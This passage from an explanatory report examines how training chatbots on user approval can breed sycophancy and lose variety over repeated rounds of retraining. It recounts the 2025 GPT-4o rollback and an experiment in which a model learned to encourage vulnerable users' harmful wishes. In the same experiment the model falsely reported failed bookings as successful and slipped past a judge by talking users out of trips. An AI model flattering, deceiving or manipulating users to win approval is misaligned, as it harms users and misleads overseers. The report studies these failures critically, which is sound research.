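The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations against the cited web pages. In the Bradley-Terry formula, citations that supported the claim next to them had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters were apparently responding to the presence of a source rather than its content. These are also correlations, and they depend on the language model having judged the web pages correctly.

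Other results from the same project give more reason to think that people vote for accurate answers. When a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access competed against models that could search, it won 90 contests, lost 126 and tied 99, and the gap was widest on factual questions. The team also ran Gemini with and without search in an ordinary chat arena, this time hiding the citations. Users still preferred the version with search on factual questions. It may have won because it was more accurate, or because its answers contained more precise dates and figures, which look authoritative even when they are wrong.

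To check that people weren't voting at random, the team asked three experts to judge 100 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is at least nine percentage points because the sample is so small. The agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since an expert and a user can both prefer the same wrong answer.

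Specialists seem to treat citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices researchers made between answers to scientific questions. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, but an answer that cited a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely.

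In a second set of 169 choices, made by annotators with PhD-level training, mismatches between the citations in the text and the list of references lowered an answer's chances of being chosen by about ten points. That set is small, and every pair came from the same two models, so another difference between the models could explain the result. Annotators can also spot a missing reference without opening any sources. They were able to open the sources, but the study doesn't show how often they did, or whether they penalised answers for citing a real paper that didn't support the claim.

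### Votes against verified facts

Very few studies compare people's choices with verified answers, and the ones that do are small or use old models. One of the most direct, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), had 12 participants compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

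That second figure depends partly on how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as the main reason for their choices, but participants overlooked the wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time because the answers were thorough and well written. If every programmer had an independent 61% chance of catching any given error, a large panel would nearly always catch it. In practice, polished writing probably fools many programmers at once, and a chatbot's user votes alone rather than as part of a panel.

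In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confident writing. They first had one group of paid workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, while another group marked specific faults such as factual errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

Next, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers were checking outputs they had designed, which isn't ideal, and the models date from 2023. But these workers were explicitly told to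 look for errors. People deciding whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have less reason to look, though they may know more about the subject they asked about.

Some people may also prefer a false answer to an unhelpful one. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants each chose five times between a false response and a true but uninformative one. They chose the false response in 273 of the 400 cases, or 68%. Training a model on choices like these rewards it for making up an answer when it has no useful true answer to give.

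More recently, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 real conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or a made-up book attributed to a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Two cases are far too few to give a rate, and none of these studies measures how often the accurate answer wins on ordinary questions.

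### A moving standard

Users' standards for a good answer also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, the site for which Li and colleagues developed style control. All the votes compared models whose versions stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Users could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual users became harsher, so the rise wasn't only due to a change in who was voting.

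Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes in which people picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change in 2024. This matters to developers who track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs down is an absolute judgement, like "both are bad", and can become more common even if the model is as accurate as it was a year earlier. The records contain no questions or answers, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people had learned to notice more mistakes or had come to expect more.

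### Which answers can a voter check?

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes the answer hard for them to judge, though how hard depends on the question.

| Request | What the user can check before voting |
|---|---|
| Fix this program | Whether it now runs, though not whether it has a security hole |
| Summarise my report | Nearly everything, if they have read the report |
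| Suggest a birthday dinner | Whether the idea appeals, which is most of what matters |
| Can I drink alcohol with this medicine? | Very little without another source |
| Will the tax office accept this deduction? | Perhaps nothing until the tax office decides |

Votes are most useful for requests like the first three. Many requests are matters of taste or judgement, with no single correct answer. Even in Search Arena, where people came to use web search, only 19% of prompts were simple factual look-ups. But recommendations and advice usually contain facts too. Two of the errors in the 50 conversations were about health, and one understated how many women in the United States die from pregnancy.

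For the medicine question, the user could check a second source before voting. That takes longer than just voting, and people aren't especially good at judging when it is worthwhile. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was right, participants who expected the question to be hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer and get the question wrong.

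Users do notice some errors. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, although a third of those said it happened rarely. Both the survey and a thumbs-down button can record only the errors that people recognise.

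## Does training on approval produce flattery and manipulation?

Users may also vote for flattery, even when they notice it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people so heavily. Part of the reward in the update's training came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published just after the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. To build an update, the company's engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update changed the use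 of feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the careful and bubbly answers earlier, a modest shift in weights can change which answer scores higher.

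The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their votes and usage with those of other users. Some staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

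*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Of the handful of candidates in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one that staff called HH, and they were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

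The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback probably left ChatGPT with a milder form of the same fault, because the restored version dated from late March and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

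### Why the A/B test missed it

An A/B test can catch a fault only if the fault worsens something the test measures. Suppose 60% of votes on flattering answers are thumbs up, compared with 50% on candid ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 60%, overall approval rises from 51% to 56%. Even if the new model also makes more mistakes, and these lower approval by two points, the test still shows a gain of three points. The training reward and the test share a bias, so when training exploits that bias, the test shows an improvement. Adding more users would make the result look more certain without removing the bias.

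A useful check for flattery has to measure something other than approval. Researchers commonly do this without votes by asking a model the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes, and counting how often the answer changes.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with advice that feels good at first but turns out badly, depending on how satisfaction is measured. HH had also won on daily return visits, so rewarding return visits might have favoured it too. People may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

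The case is limited evidence against the thumbs reward, because OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published a test that retrains the same model without that reward. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside OpenAI, that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they had no data to publish with it.

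### From biased votes to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference tuning makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Under the KL penalty described earlier, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer higher than every correction by the same gap, then:

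tuned odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

Suppose a model initially agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, which means odds of 0.25, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction. After tuning, the model agrees 29% of the time with β at 1, 40% with β at 0.5, and 97% with β at 0.1. If the reward model scores correction higher, the same training makes the model agree less. If the starting model never agrees, the tuned model won't either, because training multiplies the starting odds, which are zero.

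Real scores vary from answer to answer. Light training favours the group of answers with the higher average score, but heavy training favours the group that contains the very highest scores, so a few unusually successful pieces of flattery can outweigh many ordinary corrections. If each voter likes being agreed with, the reward model can learn to favour agreement with people on both sides of a dispute, even when the voters share no political or factual bias.

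To measure how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Selecting answers for approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic or more honest, depending on the question.

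They suspect the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, because a voter who holds a mistaken belief will like seeing it confirmed. A paid annotator reading a stranger's question may not hold the belief. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Ratings from real users provide some evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in Claude's user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for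 such distortion received thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline.

This doesn't show that users voted for the harmful part. People who confide in a chatbot may rate it generously whatever it says, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to it. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". If they had given the draft a thumbs up at the time, that vote would still count in the draft's favour.

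### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what happens when a model trains almost entirely on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down, retrained the model on them, and used the new version in the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

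| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Good news about a booking, when the user couldn't see that it had failed | Claim the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after the user took the step | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user toward it |
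| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned to manipulate people without being told to. Its answers varied at random, and the slightly more indulgent ones got better ratings. Retraining made such answers more common, so the next round's answers varied around a more indulgent starting point. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

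In those runs, harmful answers could win over every simulated user, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Background notes described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

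The other 98% of users didn't correct this because the model could give the two groups different answers. Suppose each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1.00. The gain is tiny, but it doesn't lower the majority's ratings, so training continues to push toward it. A developer who looked only at the average would see a slightly better product. The model also didn't need an explicit note that a user was gullible, since the result held when the background notes differed in other ways.

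One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the harm in any case, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were vulnerable.

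The other remedy was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The team tried several versions, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this. In therapy-style chats, the judge recognised harmful answers well, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline examples the judge let through.

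### Are simulated users a fair stand-in?

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users approve of harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They admit that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic. Their main defence is the 2% result, which requires only a few such people. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in the same year that training on human judgements could lead models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

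The defence is convincing about what is possible, but how likely that is depends on how many vulnerable people use a chatbot and how often they vote. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI, in a 2025 analysis, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population are prone to delusional thinking.

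Votes are much scarcer in practice than in the simulation. If 2% of users are vulnerable and people vote on one reply in a thousand, a developer gets two votes from vulnerable users for every 100,000 replies. A service that sends 100 million replies a day would still collect 2,000 such votes. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could find the pattern in these votes among so many others, particularly since real users don't come with a description of their character. But a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could supply similar clues, and OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

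Commercial training also includes rewards for accuracy and safety, which should make extreme behaviour less likely. When Meta trained on heart reactions from real users alongside such rewards, the visible results were cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, although averages over all users could hide behaviour aimed at a few. The experiment by Williams and colleagues dates from 2024 and used small models and conversations of one or two exchanges. They expect better training methods to produce more effective manipulation, but their trials with longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

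GPT-4o flattered so many people that users complained immediately. If a model flattered only one user in fifty, most people who tried it would see no flattery to complain about.

### Were the models sycophantic already?

Preference tuning may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three families of small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it on example answers, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*, before preference tuning.

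The team ran three sycophancy tests on each family, which gave nine comparisons. Preference tuning raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model's score before preference tuning was at least 92% of its score afterwards. In one family, the biggest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came in a later stage that doesn't use human approval and instead rewards answers software can check.

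These results don't fully rule out votes as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training pairs scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Larger models that had themselves been preference-tuned also wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The small models may have learned to agree by imitating those answers, and Yang and colleagues can't exclude this. They also didn't test a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

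Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted toward B, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor. When the user instead objected to the model's answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training changed its answers more often than its base model did.

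By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers very often. Their simulated users supplied arguments and citations as well as plain objections, which probably explains part of the difference. Neither study isolates the effect of votes. Both concern where sycophancy first appears, whereas the GPT-4o case concerns whether a new reward can add more of it to a finished model. Sycophancy can exist before the new reward is introduced and then increase under it, since in the formula above training can only multiply an existing tendency to agree.

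### What developers changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously, offer some versions to volunteers first, and list known limitations when it announces updates. OpenAI did not promise in either of its posts to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The newspaper's reporters note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Meta's character team kept votes out of reinforcement learning.

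In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and customers could soon choose its personality. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Even if a company removes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward, users' tastes can still shape the next model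 through the targets managers set.

A more technical remedy is to subtract points from an answer's score when it agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops preference tuning from increasing agreement. In the example above, where agreement earns an extra half point, the penalty is half a point, and the tuned model agrees 20% of the time, the same as before tuning. They haven't tried their version in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The method needs software that can reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement. It also leaves in place the starting model's sycophancy, which accounted for most of the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

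## What happens after many rounds of voting and retraining?

The formula for sycophancy above describes one round of preference tuning. A feedback loop repeats that round, so even a slight bias in the votes can grow with each update. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-term result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

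The image generator Midjourney makes four pictures from a prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains a new generator on it is training on users' choices.

In this model, a system generates K outputs and a user picks one. Each output x has a score r(x), and the chance of picking it is e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all K outputs. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer trains the next version only on the picked outputs, so it produces each output as often as users picked it. Users then pick from the new version's outputs.

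### The arithmetic of repeated picks

Suppose x makes up a share p(x) of what the system produces. On average, K × p(x) of the K outputs on offer are then copies of x. The user picks each copy with a chance of e^(r(x)) divided by the total for all K outputs. When K is large, that total is close to K times the average of e^r over everything the system produces. The two Ks cancel:

new share of x = old share of x × e^(r(x)) / average of e^r

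Dividing by the average just makes the shares add up to 1. If there are only two answers, each round multiplies the odds between them by e raised to the difference between their scores.

Suppose a popular but wrong answer starts with a 10% share and an accurate one with 90%. The wrong answer scores 0.5 higher, so people would choose it over the accurate one about 62% of the time. Its odds start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of about 1.65 per round, so the two answers have equal shares after ln(9) / 0.5, or about 4.4, rounds.

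| Rounds | Wrong answer's share, many outputs per choice | Wrong answer's share, two outputs per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 12% |
| 5 | 58% | 26% |
| 10 | 94% | 53% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% |

Having voters choose between two outputs slows the process, because the wrong answer can beat only one other answer at a time and is often paired with a copy of itself, but the same answer still wins. The arithmetic is the same whether voters sincerely like the wrong answer or are trying to sabotage the system.

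If voters favoured the accurate answer by the same margin, its share could rise from 10% to 94% in ten rounds. Repeated selection can therefore improve a system. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models became much better at planning problems after repeated training on selected examples of their own earlier work.

Ferbach and colleagues also linked this process to preference tuning. When each choice is among many outputs, t rounds of picking have the same result as one round of ideal preference tuning with β, the strength of the KL penalty, set to 1/t. A penalty that keeps each version close to the previous one therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. Ten rounds with β at 1 move the model as far as one round with β at 0.1. If the developer starts each round from the original model, the changes don't accumulate, and the wrong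 answer's share is 15% after every round.

### Why variety disappears

The same formula shows how the average score changes in one round:

new average of e^r = old average + variance of e^r / old average

The variance measures how much the outputs differ in e^r. As long as they differ, the better-liked ones gain share and the average rises. Because the scores have an upper limit, the average can't rise forever, so the variance must eventually shrink to zero. By then, almost everything the system produces has the top score.

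The variance can rise before it falls. In the example, it grows until the two answers are equally common, then declines. A developer who checked only the variety of answers would see an improvement for the first four rounds, while the wrong answer was becoming more common.

Outputs that tie for the top score all survive, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same as at the start. An output with a slightly lower score also disappears, but more slowly. With a score gap of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the wrong answer would need about 44 rounds to become as common as the right one.

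To test this, the researchers retrained an image generator on its own pictures for ten rounds. It had first learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In each round it made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 based on a score. In one run, the score was an image classifier's estimate of how likely the picture was to show an aeroplane, and the generator came to produce mostly aeroplanes. In another, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. That score is not designed to favour any class, but the class sizes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

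Language models can also lose variety. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kirk and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference tuning, makes outputs less diverse. Some loops also settle less smoothly than the one in the formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses repeated tuning on people's judgements of the latest model's answers, and finds that with one method, identity preference optimisation, the model can collapse or keep swinging back and forth.

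### Mixing in other data

A developer can slow or stop the collapse by adding *reference data* to every round, meaning data that didn't come from the latest picks, such as real photographs or stored outputs from the original model. In the example, suppose the reference data always contain 10% wrong answers and 90% accurate ones. With many outputs per choice, the wrong answer then levels off at a share that depends on how much reference data the developer uses.

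| Reference data as a share of training data | Wrong answer's eventual share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 19% |

A small amount of reference data therefore prevents total collapse but leaves the wrong answer dominant. Even if the reference data contained only accurate answers, the wrong answer would still settle at about 75% when reference data made up 10% of the training data. Accurate reference data would have to make up at least 39% of the training data to eliminate the wrong answer.

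Ferbach and colleagues proved that a mixed system stays within a fixed distance of its reference data, measured by KL divergence, if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. The limit is half for two outputs and a quarter for four. A system with a larger share of picks may still be stable, but the proof doesn't cover it. In their image test, where two-thirds of the data were real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score rose for a while, then levelled off.

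The developer still has to choose the reference data. Stored outputs from the original model preserve its variety along with its mistakes. Newly collected data cost money and may contain text or pictures generated by earlier versions of the same system.

### When voters disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each output a single score, as if everyone had the same taste. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studies repeated Bradley-Terry choices by two parties. A system's owner selects outputs to train on. The public then selects from the new version's outputs, for example by upvoting or sharing them, and these selections join the data pool for the next round.

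If the owner and the public share any favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's taste decides only among those. In a small test with the language model GPT-2, the public preferred replies of five or six words, the owner preferred shorter ones, and replies settled at around four words.

The owner's advantage depends on how the model is set up: the system trains directly on the owner's selections, while the public's selections affect it only through the pool. If both selections went fully into each update and each choice were made from many outputs, their multipliers would combine. The order of the selections wouldn't matter, and the output with the highest total score would win.

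The researchers also proved that when the two sides' favourites differ, this process can't have three properties at once: keeping what each side alone likes best, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching the same result from any starting point. They present this as a limit on all repeated Bradley-Terry selection, but that seems too broad given their next paper.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by the same four researchers, each pick follows one of two conflicting tastes, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. This protects rare outputs. When a group's favourite becomes scarce, few of the other outputs on offer appeal to that group, so it picks its favourite far more often than the favourite's share would suggest.

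With only two possible outputs and many copies on offer, their update has a simple solution. Suppose each group prefers its own favourite by the same gap, and let E stand for e^(gap). The favourite of the group that makes a share q of the picks ends up with this share of the outputs:

(q × (E + 1) − 1) / (E − 1)

If the result is negative, that favourite disappears. The table gives the results for a minority.

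| Minority's share of picks | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 37% | 40% |
| 30% | 0% | 24% | 29% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Minorities with strong preferences keep roughly their share of the picks, while those with mild preferences lose most or all of it. If voters are evenly split between two favourites, each ends up with half the picks, wherever the system started. This simple case has all three properties listed as incompatible in the earlier theorem.

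In the researchers' 25-round test on CIFAR-10, more variety was lost than the theory predicted. An even split between two preferences left about as much variety as three equally common classes would have. A 40–60 split left about as much as two. With a 30–70 split or a more uneven one, nearly all the pictures belonged to one class. According to the formula, the pictures favored by a 30% minority should survive if its preferences are strong, so perhaps the preferences in the test weren't strong enough, or training errors wiped out those pictures.

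A 30-round test with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, more closely resembled ordinary preference tuning. One reward model scored answers for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting answers for only one quality made the other worse. Alternating evenly between the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved more variety. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47–49% under a single reward.

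The method works only if the developer keeps different groups' preferences separate. If 60% of voters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B, a reward model fitted to all the votes scores A about 0.4 higher than B. With repeated training on that single score, the system would eventually stop producing B.

### When tastes change

People may also come to like what they see most often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this to the model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, citing evidence that biased AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions. In their version, an output's score depends on how well its features match users' current preferences, and after every round those preferences move part of the way toward the system's average output.

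When users' tastes change, the starting point can decide which output becomes the favourite, whereas with fixed tastes a small starting share only delays the favourite from taking over. Wei and colleagues proved that a system trained only on picks has one possible end state for each output, in which that output has taken over completely. An output eventually takes over if it has a large enough lead at the start, users' tastes are close enough to it, and no other output has exactly the same features.

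The researchers illustrated this on CIFAR-10. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead when users initially preferred them. But preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the average output in each round, so they were still mostly the original ones after 20 rounds, and fixed preferences would have given much the same result. The researchers report that changing this rate didn't alter the general pattern.

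With enough reference data, the system has only one possible end state. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes. However, the proof doesn't cover this experiment. If users choose as the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the proof applies only when their picks make up less than 0.3% of the training data. In the experiment, picks made up 10%, and the simulated users followed their preferences much more strictly than the formula predicts.

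Wei and colleagues also asked which reference data would protect variety with the least data. They tried to keep four classes at 8% or more each, although the simulated users preferred aeroplanes. An even mix of classes failed to do this when it made up half of the training data, but a mix weighted toward the four classes succeeded when it made up only a third. A developer using this method would need to know in advance what users prefer and which outputs deserve protection.

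### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to beliefs. They propose that the loop between people and chatbots will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change, because people count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a certain herb cures headaches, and a later version learns the claim from users' conversations and repeats it. The person takes this as independent confirmation, becomes more confident and tells the chatbot again.

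In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The outcome depends on this product:

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

If it is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

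The theorem shows that the group misses the true value but not by how much, so the error could be small. People also tend to give each voice less weight in a bigger group, so the threshold doesn't mean that every large population is in danger. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these are.

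The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, which held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarised everyone's beliefs and presented the summary as expert opinion. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the expert, and no agent received outside evidence, which would normally correct a mistaken belief.

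For evidence from real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how diverse those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend in diversity bent downward when the site switched to a new version of the model, and it did at all three switches they could test. Most other causes would change gradually, so a sudden bend gives some reason to suspect the new version.

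Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the team followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for even if it learned nothing from them. The study didn't examine votes, and it measured the range of subjects people raised, which can shrink without anyone coming to believe something false.

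### How closely do real systems match the models?

The strongest predictions assume that a system trains almost entirely on its own selected outputs. Commercial chatbots also train on web text, annotators' judgements and tasks with answers that software can check. Meta used heart reactions as only one of three rewards. But the other training data may not be fully independent of the loop. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included GPT-3 outputs users had selected and shared. It warns that such selection acts as a hidden reward that developers may struggle to control.

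How much the effects of voting accumulate also depends on whether each version builds on the previous one. Companies regularly start again from a newly trained base model, which interrupts the accumulation unless the new model was trained on the old one's outputs. Where updates do build on each other, ten rounds would take about two days at Cursor's fastest reported pace of one release every five hours.

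Another assumption in the models is that the gap in scores stays the same. Real voters may tire of an answer they see everywhere, or discover that it is wrong and start voting against it. Developers can also step in, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

All of these retraining experiments used simulated choosers, and most ran for 10 to 30 rounds. Researchers would need the outputs, the votes and the full mix of training data for many successive versions to test the predictions on a deployed system. A public record of that kind may not exist. Meta has described 15 versions of its character model, but votes only helped to rank candidate answers. Botto has run a weekly loop since 2021, but it makes pictures, so researchers can't use it to test whether accurate answers would survive.

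## How do recommender systems' feedback loops compare?

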